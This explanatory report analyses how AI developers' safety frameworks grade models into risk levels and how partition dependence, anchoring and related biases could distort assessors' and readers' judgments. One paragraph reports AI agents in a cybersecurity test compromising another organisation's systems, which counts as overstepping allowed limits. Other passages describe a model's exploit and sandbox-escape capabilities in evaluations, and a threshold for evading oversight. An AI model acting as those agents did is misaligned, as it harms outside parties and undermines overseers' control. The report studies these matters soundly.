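# How graded risk levels and thresholds affect the judgment of people who read AI safety evaluations

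## How AI safety frameworks sort models into levels, and how levels could bias judgment

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. These tests produce many results that are hard to compare. To turn them into decisions, most large developers sort each model into one of a few ordered *levels*, or tiers, with names like "High" and "Critical", and promise particular safeguards for each. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which abilities call for which safeguards, where "frontier" means the most advanced models of the day. The line between two levels is called a *threshold*, especially when crossing it triggers an action.

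Frontier AI safety policies are now common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies whose policies include accountability rules and eight whose policies set conditions for halting development. Most of the policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The European Union has its own tiers, set in law.

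Levels are useful because a board member cannot weigh every test result, and because a promise to act at a fixed threshold is harder to evade than a promise to be careful. But levels may also change what people believe about a model. Someone who sorts a model into one of three levels might judge it differently if there were five, and someone who reads "High" might conclude more, or less, than the tests support. No known published controlled experiment has tested this on readers of frontier AI evaluations. The companies' documents show where such errors could occur, but estimates of their size have to come from theory and other fields.

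### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI published four notices about its model Astra within a month in 2026, and they show in unusual detail how a model's scores lead to a decision. The rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

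Under these rules, every covered model first goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a level. Staff compile the results, with any doubts about them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model has reached a level, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" by human experts. If the group decides that the model has reached a level, a second document sets out the safeguards, and the group judges whether they are enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. OpenAI says that the choice of level depends on the test scores and also on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

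OpenAI published its first notice about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, on 7 August 2026. The night before, the company had concluded from preliminary tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for the model. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Without waiting for a firm answer, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, and monitored every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks through software tools.

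Some of the delays that month did not follow from the level. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents running a cybersecurity test had compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both that incident and the possible Critical level as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident. Its decision of 7 August led it to extend monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools.

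OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the firm verdict on 1 September. A model counts as Critical if it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the test's answers might have been in Astra's training data (contamination), so it built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protections to run commands on the host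 machine, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

That is strong evidence, but the "Critical" rating can't be calculated from it. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a test the model could pass. Someone also had to decide that these results, taken together, met a definition containing the words "many" and "critical systems". That decision may well have been right, but the number and names of the levels could influence judgments like it.

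OpenAI released the model two days later. It had said that a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first, with wider access for defenders later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for outsiders, gives the Critical level in its second sentence and again in the first of seven numbered points. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had already given the Critical designation as the reason the news mattered.

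An *assessor* gathers evidence and assigns a level. A *reader* makes a decision based on a reported level, and might be an executive approving a release, a board member, or a regulator. The Safety Advisory Group reads a report that colleagues wrote, but it counts as an assessor because it assigns the level.

Assessors see the scores and must choose from a set of levels, while many readers see only the chosen level and a few paragraphs of explanation. A poorly designed set of levels could lead an assessor to choose the wrong one, and a reader could misread even a well-chosen level. The companies also separate the two roles to different degrees. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level, and one of them then decides whether to approve the model for deployment. That officer already knows the evidence, which should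 help, but also helped assign the level and so does not come to it fresh.

### The main schemes in December 2026

OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because they "were not operationally involved" in the work, leaving High, Critical, and an unnamed region below High. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. For Critical models, the 2025 text also calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard of safeguards. Most definitions are in words, but one is partly numerical. A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if, among other possibilities, it lets the company achieve a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but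 the definitions it applied to Astra in September match the 2025 text.

Google DeepMind's main threshold is the Critical Capability Level. To set it, the company traces the foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one (*Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind, 2026). The framework has one such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, one for cyberattacks, one for harmful manipulation (marked as exploratory), and two for AI that speeds up or automates AI research. The current version also has a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that would be "significant but not severe". Google DeepMind added this level on 17 April 2026, according to a later note in its September 2025 post on the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). So far only two areas have a Tracked level: chemical, biological,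 radiological and nuclear threats, and a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight.

The company therefore divides some dangers more finely than others, with three regions for biological weapons but only two for cyberattacks. It sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical level to warn staff before a model reaches that level. If a model crosses the threshold but staff judge that it is still far from the Critical level and that the risk is acceptable, they may move the threshold. A model that reaches no level counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. A model that reaches a Critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release.

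Meta has three levels: Critical, High, and "Moderate or lower". A model is High if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta lists, such as the automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software. It is Critical if continued development could already do so, or if deployment would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Before releasing a High or Critical model, Meta requires safeguards that reduce the risk to that of a "Moderate or lower" model. Meta calls the levels "risk thresholds", so readers may confuse them with the boundaries between levels.

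Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also sets capability thresholds and ties safeguards to them. The company also publishes risk reports that sum up each danger with a *verbal risk rating*, such as "very low". Unlike OpenAI's "Critical", which comes at the start of the process, this rating describes the risk that remains after safeguards and all other factors have had their effect.

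The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one scheme for uses of AI and another for general-purpose models. Under the first, it bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, requires disclosure in cases such as chatbots, and leaves most other uses alone. Under the second, it presumes that a model can pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. OpenAI covers such duties in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on legal compute thresholds, unlike its Preparedness Framework.

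| Scheme | What it grades | Levels | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability, by area | High; Critical | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Capability, by area | Tracked (two areas); Critical | Review of remaining risk; at Critical, a safety case too |
| Anthropic | Capability; separately, remaining risk | Capability thresholds; ratings such as "very low" | Safeguards tied to thresholds; ratings inform decisions |
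| Meta | Risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower; High; Critical | Safeguards before release; at Critical, before further development |
| EU AI Act, uses | Purpose of the system | Banned; high-risk; disclosure duties; the rest | Legal duties by tier |
| EU AI Act, models | Training computation | Above or below 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |

Safety frameworks can use the same word for different levels. At OpenAI, "Critical" is the higher of two thresholds. At Google DeepMind, it is the main threshold, with nothing above it for misuse, so its practical role is closer to that of OpenAI's "High". The levels also don't all measure the same thing. A model could have Critical capability and "very low" remaining risk, because the first describes what the model could do without safeguards and the second describes how likely harm is with them in place.

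Some labels also reflect the assessor's uncertainty. For most of August, Astra's status was that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical, and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase to define its Tracked level for stealth. A model can get such a label because it is powerful or because the tests so far are weak, and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which.

### Four ways a level could distort a judgment

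*Partition dependence* is the tendency of people's probability judgments to shift with the number and grouping of the categories they are given. A *partition* is one way of dividing a range of possibilities into categories. Suppose someone with no idea where a friend's lost keys are has to estimate the chances that they are in the car, in the house or elsewhere. A natural starting point is one-third for each. If the house is then split into kitchen, bedroom and hall, the same approach gives each of the five places one-fifth. The probability for the house as a whole rises from one-third to three-fifths, even though nobody has learned anything new about the keys. The assumption that all the listed categories are equally likely is called the *ignorance prior*. Most people adjust it for what they know, and partition dependence appears when they adjust too little.

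In the same way, an assessor who had to divide probability among Meta's three levels would start by giving Critical one third. If Meta split "Moderate or lower" into three levels, that starting probability would fall to one fifth. However, the frameworks mostly require assessors to choose a single level, not to give each level a probability. The effect is therefore most relevant to expert panels and forecasts that inform the decision, and to readers who estimate how likely the next model is to be Critical.

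*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number or label they have already seen. Someone valuing a second-hand bicycle after seeing the seller's £300 tag will probably give a figure nearer £300 than they would have otherwise. AI assessors often see earlier labels too. Before testing starts, Meta picks a "reference class" of comparable models and then tracks how the new model performs against expectations. It also presumes that a model with minor modifications has the same level as the original. OpenAI's assessors worked for more than three weeks after the company had announced that Astra might be Critical. Nothing OpenAI has published shows whether the announcement affected the September verdict, and the exploits would have supported the same verdict without it.

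The *compromise effect* is the tendency of an option to become more popular when other options make it the middle one. For example, a customer who always buys the smaller of a café's two coffee sizes might switch to the larger one once the café adds an even larger size, even though she is no thirstier than before. High is the middle of Meta's three levels, so an assessor who is unsure which level to choose could be drawn to it. The effect may matter more when assessors choose actions than when they choose levels. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that a model's capabilities have crossed a threshold, find that they have not, or ask for more research. It can also find the safeguards sufficient, find them insufficient, or ask for further evaluation. In both cases, asking for more evidence is the middle option. That will often be the right decision, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether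 the group asks for more evidence too often.

A *boundary effect* occurs when people treat a difference that crosses a category line as larger than an equal difference within a category. For example, three children have temperatures of 37.7, 37.9 and 38.1 degrees, and their parents count 38 as a fever. The third child seems ill to them and the other two seem fine, although the second child's temperature is equally far from the other two. The EU's line for models could lead to the same mistake, because it divides a continuous quantity, training computation. Models trained with 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 times 10^25 FLOP are evenly spaced, but a reader might see one ordinary model and two dangerous ones.

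### When a shift counts as bias

Levels are supposed to influence people, so influence alone doesn't show bias. A judgment is biased if it changes when the description changes but the evidence does not. The key-hunter's judgment was biased in this sense, because relisting the rooms gave him no new information about the keys. The bicycle buyer is a harder case, because a price tag is some evidence of what a bicycle is worth. The buyer is biased only to the extent that the tag affects the buyer's estimate more than that evidence justifies. An earlier model's level is likewise real evidence about its successor.

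Following a rule that sets a threshold for action is not in itself a bias. If a school requires children with a temperature of 38 degrees or more to stay home, parents who keep home a child at 38.1 and send one at 37.9 are following the rule. They make a mistake if they also conclude that the first child is much sicker. Similarly, an OpenAI executive who demands High safeguards for a model just over the threshold, but not for a near-identical model just under it, is doing what the framework prescribes. One can object to where the threshold is, or to having a sharp threshold at all, but those are objections to the rule. The executive would be biased if they came to see the first model as dangerous and the second as safe.

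Bias from levels is easiest to test in assessors, because they have the underlying evidence. A study can give two groups of assessors the same results but different sets of levels, then check whether their risk estimates differ. Bias is harder to test in readers, because the level is most of the evidence many of them have. Someone who knows only that a model is "High" learns more from a scheme with five levels than from one with two, and ought to respond differently. A fair test would also give both groups of readers the underlying results, or would compare each group's beliefs with what the label supports when it is properly understood.

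A change in readers' estimates when the levels change is not necessarily bias, because people may reasonably treat the choice of levels as information from whoever made it. If Google DeepMind adds a lower level for biological threats, for example, a reader might infer that its experts expect models to reach that level soon, and raise her estimate accordingly. This objection has some force against any experiment in which participants could suppose that an expert chose the levels. It is much weaker when they know the levels are arbitrary, or when they judge the same case under both sets of levels and can see that only the wording differs.

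Incentives can also bias judgment, separately from any effect of the levels themselves. A company stands to lose money when its model reaches a level that delays release, and its assessors know that. If they understate the model's risk as a result, the cause is a conflict of interest, which redrawing the levels would not remove. An outsider may not be able to tell whether a model was rated just below a threshold because of the evidence, a quirk of the scale, or someone's wish to release it.

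## What theory predicts when a continuous risk is cut into levels

The danger an AI model poses is a matter of degree. A model that can break into 20 of 100 test systems is slightly more dangerous than one that can break into 19, and no natural gap separates harmless models from harmful ones. Sorting models into three or four levels therefore discards information, however skilled and honest the assessors are. Some of the resulting errors follow from arithmetic alone. Others depend on how people form estimates and make choices, and for these, theory can predict the direction of the error but not its size.

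### What a label leaves out

Suppose that assessors score each model's risk from 0 to 1, that all scores are equally common, and that there is one threshold, at 0.5. If a reader learns only that a model is above the threshold, the best guess for its score is 0.75, the average for the upper half. For a model below the threshold, the best guess is 0.25. Models at 0.49 and 0.51 then seem half the scale apart, while models at 0.01 and 0.49 seem the same. These inferences are correct for a reader who knows only which side of the threshold each model is on. A reader who also knew the scores and still saw a wide gap between 0.49 and 0.51 would be showing a boundary effect.

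When different risks are given the same level, the differences between them disappear. Risk analysts call this *range compression*. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu graded twelve infections that Canadians might catch from donated blood, and calculated a risk figure for each by multiplying its frequency by a severity score. The infections graded "low" had figures from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

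The top level of an AI framework has no upper limit, so it covers a wider range of risk as models improve. A model that barely met OpenAI's definition of Critical and a far stronger successor would get the same label. The EU's presumption of systemic risk likewise covers a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and one trained with a hundred times as many.

A single label also hides the assessor's uncertainty. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, tried to classify one forecast of the cost of earthquake damage under several sets of cut-offs. About a third of the probability fell in one category and two-thirds in the next, so no single label fitted. The more likely label also changed with the cut-offs, from "serious" when that category covered 20 to 40 units of cost to "catastrophic" when "catastrophic" began at 20.

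Cutting a continuous risk into levels hides differences in risk within each level. Those differences matter for questions such as which of two High models should get scarce security staff first, or how quickly a company's models are becoming more dangerous. They don't matter to someone applying a rule that depends only on the threshold, such as one that requires the same safeguards for every High model.

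### When the smaller risk gets the higher rating

Cutting a single quantity into levels creates ties but never puts two cases in the wrong order. Combining two quantities into one rating, after each has been cut into levels, can put cases in the wrong order. Such ratings usually come from a *risk matrix*, a table with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a rating in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these tables can give higher ratings to smaller risks, an error known as rank reversal.

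Cox's simplest example has two rows and two columns. A hazard rates high if both its probability and its severity are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If both scales run from 0 to 1 and are cut at 0.5, a hazard with probability 0.55 and severity 0.10 rates medium, with an expected loss (probability times severity) of 0.055. A hazard with probability 0.45 and severity 0.45 rates low, although its expected loss is 0.2025, nearly four times as much.

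In this table, a low rating can mean any expected loss up to 0.25, a medium rating any loss up to 0.5, and a high rating any loss from 0.25 to 1. Two hazards can therefore be ranked with certainty only if one is rated high and the other low. If hazards are spread evenly over the table, one pair in eight meets this condition. Cox reports that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

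*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats a more practical example from Cox and colleagues, based on a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but each of the first machine's spills counts as negligible, so it rates medium while the second machine rates high.

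The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, as they tend to be wherever people have worked to prevent disasters. Suppose probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard at 0.375 on both has an expected loss of about 0.14 and is rated low, while one with probability 0.65 and severity 0.10 has an expected loss of 0.065 and is rated medium. Under this assumption, every hazard rated medium is a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. Ranking them with the matrix would be less accurate than tossing a coin, which is why Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless".

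Reversals may be less common in real cases. In the blood data, frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet the infections rated medium were all greater risks than those rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues found reversals only after they added four artificial hazards that followed the trend in the data. However, no real infection rated above medium, so the data tested only the lower part of the matrix. The researchers recommend keeping risk matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

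Cox also worked out what a matrix needs to avoid the worst errors. One minimal requirement is that every hazard with the top rating should be a greater risk than every hazard with the bottom rating. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains why this takes at least three ratings. A line joining hazards of equal expected loss slopes down across the table, while the borders between cells are vertical or horizontal. The line therefore crosses the border between two neighbouring cells, and some hazards in the lower-rated cell are worse than some in the higher-rated one. A middle rating keeps the top and bottom cells apart, but it also gives assessors a middle option to choose when they are undecided.

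Most frontier safety frameworks don't use a risk matrix, so these results don't apply to them directly. But a definition that requires several things at once has a similar weakness. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by exploiting many hardened systems without human help. If assessors scored models from 0 to 1 on target difficulty and independence, and required at least 0.5 on both, a model at 0.51 on both would qualify. A model at 0.95 for difficulty and 0.49 for independence would not, although it could break much harder targets with a little more help. If danger were the product of the two scores, the model that failed to qualify would be nearly twice as dangerous (0.47 against 0.26). The example shows that a list of minimum requirements can misrank models, but not that OpenAI has misranked any, because danger may not work like a product.

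A warning scale can keep its levels and still avoid these errors. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) base several levels of weather warning on probabilistic forecasts.

### How the list of levels could change an estimate

Partition dependence is a different kind of error, because it can affect people who have all the evidence. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, the proposed explanation is that a person's estimate mixes what they believe about an event with the ignorance prior of equal chances for every category. In simple form:

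judged probability = w(k/n) + (1 − w)p

Here *n* is the number of levels on the list, and *k* is the number of those levels that count as the event in question. The considered probability, *p*, is the probability the person would give based on the evidence alone, and *w* is the weight they give to the ignorance prior. Their judgment depends only on the evidence when *w* is 0 and only on the list when *w* is 1.

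Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that a model is High or above, and a reader gives a weight *w* of 0.3 to an even split across the levels and the remaining 0.7 to the evidence. On a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical, two of the four levels are High or above, so the reader's estimate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 0.22. If Low and Medium are merged into Below High, two of the three levels are High or above, and the estimate rises to 0.27 without any new evidence. The value of 0.3 is illustrative, and a smaller *w* would produce a smaller shift.

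The scale can also lead readers to underestimate danger, because it pulls estimates toward *k/n* and so lowers them when the evidence of danger is strong. If the considered probability were 90%, the same reader would say 78% on the four-level scale and 83% on the three-level one.

The wording of a question can have the same effect as the scale. A board member who asks "Will the next model be Critical?" has two answers in mind, while one who asks "Which level will the next model reach?" may have four. If the evidence supports a 5% chance of Critical, the formula gives 18.5% for the first question and 11% for the second. People may also drop levels they have ruled out before they count, as Fox proposes in *Partition-Edit-Count*. In August 2026, a reader who assumed that Astra was at least High had only two levels left, so the ignorance prior for Critical was one half.

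For rare events, the exact formula matters a lot. Under the weighted average, a reader with a *w* of 0.3 who is asked whether a model is Critical will never give a probability below 15%, even if the evidence supports one in a thousand. That seems too extreme for a careful reader. *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026) also uses an equal-weight term, but for decisions, as described below. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) instead raises each probability to a power, λ, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A λ of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a λ of 0 makes them all equal.

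Suleymanov fitted this model to people's estimates of how many heads would come up in ten coin tosses. The best-fitting λ was about 0.69 for students at Berkeley and 0.23 for customers at a food court in Pittsburgh. At these values, a considered probability of one in a thousand on a yes-or-no question becomes about 1 in 120 for the students and 1 in 6 for the customers. The two formulas are closer for less extreme probabilities. If the evidence gives Low 70%, Medium 20%, High 7% and Critical 3%, "High or above" comes to 18% on the four-level scale and 21% on the three-level one with the students' λ.

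The best λ also varied widely between groupings of the same coin tosses. A weight measured on one AI company's scale might therefore be wrong for another's, which makes the size of the shift harder to predict than its direction.

Readers probably need more protection than assessors do from the bias that a list of levels introduces. Five studies in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) support the idea that people start by giving each listed option an equal probability and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it, so expertise in probability alone is not enough to prevent it. An assessor who has spent weeks testing a model should therefore rely less on the list of levels than a board member who has read a summary.

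The number of items on a list can affect decisions too. In Guhling and Römeis's model, people judge an option partly by a plain average of the outcomes listed, so an outcome that appears on two lines gets more weight than it would on one. Splitting one of two outcomes in two raises its share of the lines from a half to two-thirds, while a further split raises it only to three-quarters. In their online experiment, the first split increased the share of people choosing the option favoured by the split by about 19.5 percentage points. The participants were choosing between gambles, but a memo that lists four kinds of cyberattack and gives biological weapons a single line could influence a release decision in the same way.

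### Anchoring as insufficient adjustment

The ignorance prior is one possible starting point for an estimate. Anchoring is the more general case, in which the starting point can be any number a person has just seen or worked out. According to the account that Wall summarises, people adjust from that number toward the answer but typically stop too soon. If they cover a share *c* of the distance between an anchor *a* and the estimate *e* that the evidence supports, they end up at:

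estimate = a + c(e − a)

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that a model is Critical, and readers move 80% of the way from the last figure they saw to that 10%. A reader who has just seen 40% will say 16%, and one who has just seen 2% will say 8.4%. The 80% is again only illustrative.

The formula is harder to apply when the anchor is a word. A reader who knows that the previous model was rated High must first decide how dangerous "High" means that model was, and readers will interpret it differently. The theory therefore predicts only that a more alarming label will lead to a higher estimate.

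Anchoring and partition dependence can also occur together. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models an expert's answer as a weighted average of the expert's underlying probability, a partition dependence component and two anchors from answers to earlier questions. It reports that the order of the questions, and whether they share a page, can change the amount of bias. An AI company that asks its experts about cyberattacks and then about biological weapons could therefore get a different estimate for biological weapons than if it had reversed the order. If the weights can be estimated, an analyst can calculate the underlying probability from the expert's answer. In the example with four levels, subtracting 0.15 from the judged 0.22 and dividing by 0.7 gives the considered probability of 0.10.

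### How a third option changes a choice between two

The compromise effect concerns choices, not probabilities. Take two options, A and B, and add a third, C, that makes B the middle one. The effect occurs if B gains on A:

P(B from A, B, C) / P(A from A, B, C) > P(B from A, B) / P(A from A, B)

Here P(B from A, B, C) is the share of people who choose B when all three are available. We compare only A and B because C will take some support from both. A common benchmark in the theory of choice is that adding C should not change the ratio of A's share to B's.

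Suppose 100 board members must choose between releasing a model to everyone with monitoring (A) and releasing it only to vetted users (B). Sixty choose A and 40 choose B. They are then given a third option, withholding the model entirely (C), and ten choose it. If C drew votes from A and B in proportion to their original support, A would have 54 votes and B 36. If A and B had 45 each instead, that would be a compromise effect, because B gained votes after becoming the middle option. The result would be more striking because people who want to withhold a model would otherwise probably have favoured vetted release, so C should have taken more votes from B than from A.

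People can therefore influence a decision by adding an option. Someone who wanted vetted release could propose withholding the model, expecting that proposal to fail but to make vetted release look moderate. Krisper suggests a similar tactic for rating scales. Because people avoid extreme positions, it can make sense to add a more extreme level so that they will use the one that was previously at the end.

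However, a risk level is supposed to describe what evaluators found, and clear evidence leaves them little room for choice. If a model has taken full control of a hardened operating system, adding a level above Critical does not change what it did. The effect is more plausible when the evidence is ambiguous, because the middle level may then be the easiest to defend to colleagues. It is also more plausible when a committee chooses a response, because that choice depends partly on how much risk and cost its members will accept.

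### When levels carry real information

Much of this behaviour may be rational, because readers can infer something about what the designers know from their choice of levels. Suppose that a reader gives an AI company's models a 10% chance of reaching its top level within a year. The company then adds a warning level just below it. The reader thinks there was a 60% chance of that change if the company's experts expected the models to reach the top level, and a 20% chance if they did not. If the reader trusts those experts' expectations, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, raises the 10% to 25%, even though no one has published a new test result.

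The same idea can explain the compromise and boundary effects. A board member who is unsure how cautious to be may choose the middle option because the staff presumably thought their list covered the reasonable choices. A cut-off may mark a real change in danger, such as the point at which an attacker no longer needs an expert's help. Two models on either side of it would then differ more in danger than you would expect from their scores.

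This explanation is weakest for the number of levels. Counting levels would be sensible if designers drew the lines so that each level held about the same number of models. AI frameworks instead define levels by what models can do or how much harm they could cause, so a reader can infer little about how many models will reach Critical from knowing that it is one of three levels. A company may also merge its lower levels for convenience, as OpenAI did in 2025. A reader who accepts that reason should not change their estimate of how many models will reach Critical, but the ignorance-prior model predicts that the estimate will rise.

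### One prediction for each bias

Suppose that an experiment gives all its readers the same full test results and tells them that a coin toss decided which format they saw. Each bias would then leave a different trace:

- With partition dependence, readers who see "Below High, High, Critical" will give a higher probability that the model is High or above than readers who see "Low, Medium, High, Critical". If *w* is 0.3, the gap will be five percentage points. Should individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 250 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
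- With anchoring, readers whose answer form contains a made-up example of "60%" will give higher estimates than readers whose form contains "5%", even though both groups know that the example has nothing to do with the model.
- With the compromise effect, adding the option of withholding the model will raise the number of readers who choose vetted release relative to the number who choose general release.
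- With a boundary effect, readers who see three models that pass 62%, 68% and 74% of a test will judge the second and third to be further apart in danger than the first and second if the threshold is at 70%. If the threshold is at 65%, they will judge the first and second to be further apart.

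## Experiments on estimates: partition dependence and anchoring

Most experiments on partition dependence ask two groups the same question with different lists of options or different wording, then compare their answers. Anchoring experiments also compare groups, but they vary an irrelevant number instead of the list. Partition dependence usually appears, but a large recent replication found it weaker than the original studies suggested, and its size varies greatly from one question to the next. Most participants were ordinary adults or students estimating a probability themselves, which is closer to what an expert panel does than to what a board member does when reading the word "High".

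### Missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave experienced mechanics a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. Six of its seven main branches named a type of cause, such as a weak battery, a faulty fuel system or vandalism, and the last was "all other problems". The mechanics were asked to imagine 100 cars that would not start and to say how many belonged under each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

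Mechanics moved only about half of the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems", although all of them belonged there. Suppose that mechanics who saw the full tree put 40 of the 100 cars under those three branches. With the shorter tree, they would have added 20 cars to "all other problems" and spread the other 20 over the causes still listed. People who weren't mechanics moved a much smaller share into "all other problems".

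Starting from an even split across the branches would produce an error in this direction. With seven branches, "all other problems" starts at about 14 cars in 100, and with four it starts at 25, regardless of how many cases the missing branches would have covered. The error could also arise because named causes come to mind more easily than unnamed ones, because people are unsure what a category covers, or because they guess what the experimenter wants. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, concluded that these other explanations could not fully account for partition dependence.

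The mechanics were reading a diagram that someone else had drawn, which makes them more like readers of an AI evaluation than most of the participants described below. A board member who sees a level for each of OpenAI's three areas may give too little thought to a danger outside them, such as harmful manipulation. Giving such dangers less thought could be partly sensible if the company left out the ones its experts thought least likely. The fault-tree result shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which tree led to more accurate answers.

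### One event, two wordings

A list of possibilities can affect people's estimates even when the wording of a question only implies it. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked about the same event in two ways, changing only the wording. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so the ignorance prior is one half. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, so the ignorance prior is one seventh.

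Their participants were small groups of undergraduates and MBA students at American universities. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, collected the original figures before repeating the studies. In one study, 94 people answered three questions like the Sunday one. Of those who saw the list-like wording, 49% gave the even-split answer for the list, compared with 19% of those who saw the yes-or-no wording.

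List-like wording might simply make events sound less likely, so Fox and Rottenstreich also asked 42 people for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so an even split across days gives 71%. This is more than one half, so list-like wording should raise estimates here. The average answer was 72% with the list-like wording and 61% with the other wording.

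They then tested people who had some evidence to go on. Seventy-three participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, K.T., and estimated her chance of an offer. The median estimate was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the wording that suggested a share of the available places. In the last study, 144 people chose between a sure payment and a bet that one company's shares would rise more than those of any other company in the 30-company Dow Jones index. Among people given the yes-or-no wording, 23% chose the bet, compared with 11% of those given the list-like wording.

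Ding and Feldman asked 603 American adults, recruited online, updated versions of all these questions. They registered their plan before collecting data. Each person answered every question in random order and saw only one type of wording.

| Question | Even-split answer (yes-or-no / list wording) | Average answer (yes-or-no / list wording) | Implied weight *w* | Did the wording matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
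| Will Sunday be the hottest day? | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% | 0.15 | Yes |
| Will Michigan win the lacrosse league's scoring title? | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.08 | On one of two tests |
| Will IBM's shares rise most of the 30? | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% | 0.04 | No |
| Will the hottest day be a weekday? | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Will K.T. get a job offer? | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% | 0.31 | Yes |
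| Bet on IBM's shares, or take $10? | 50% / 3% | 21.0% / 23.8% took the bet | – | No |

Most of the effects were weaker than in 2003. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two group averages by the spread of individual answers. For the weekday question, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48. The three questions at the top of the table originally had a joint figure of 0.55, and their new separate figures were 0.25, 0.15 and 0.08. The effect for the job question fell least, from 0.47 to 0.40.

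Ding and Feldman call this a "mostly successful" replication. Their plan required at least three of the four original studies to replicate, and three did. However, one of those was the study with three questions, and they decided only after seeing the data that support on two of the three would count as success. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". Both descriptions are defensible. The wording changed most of the estimates but not the decision about the bet, which matters here because AI frameworks are meant to guide decisions.

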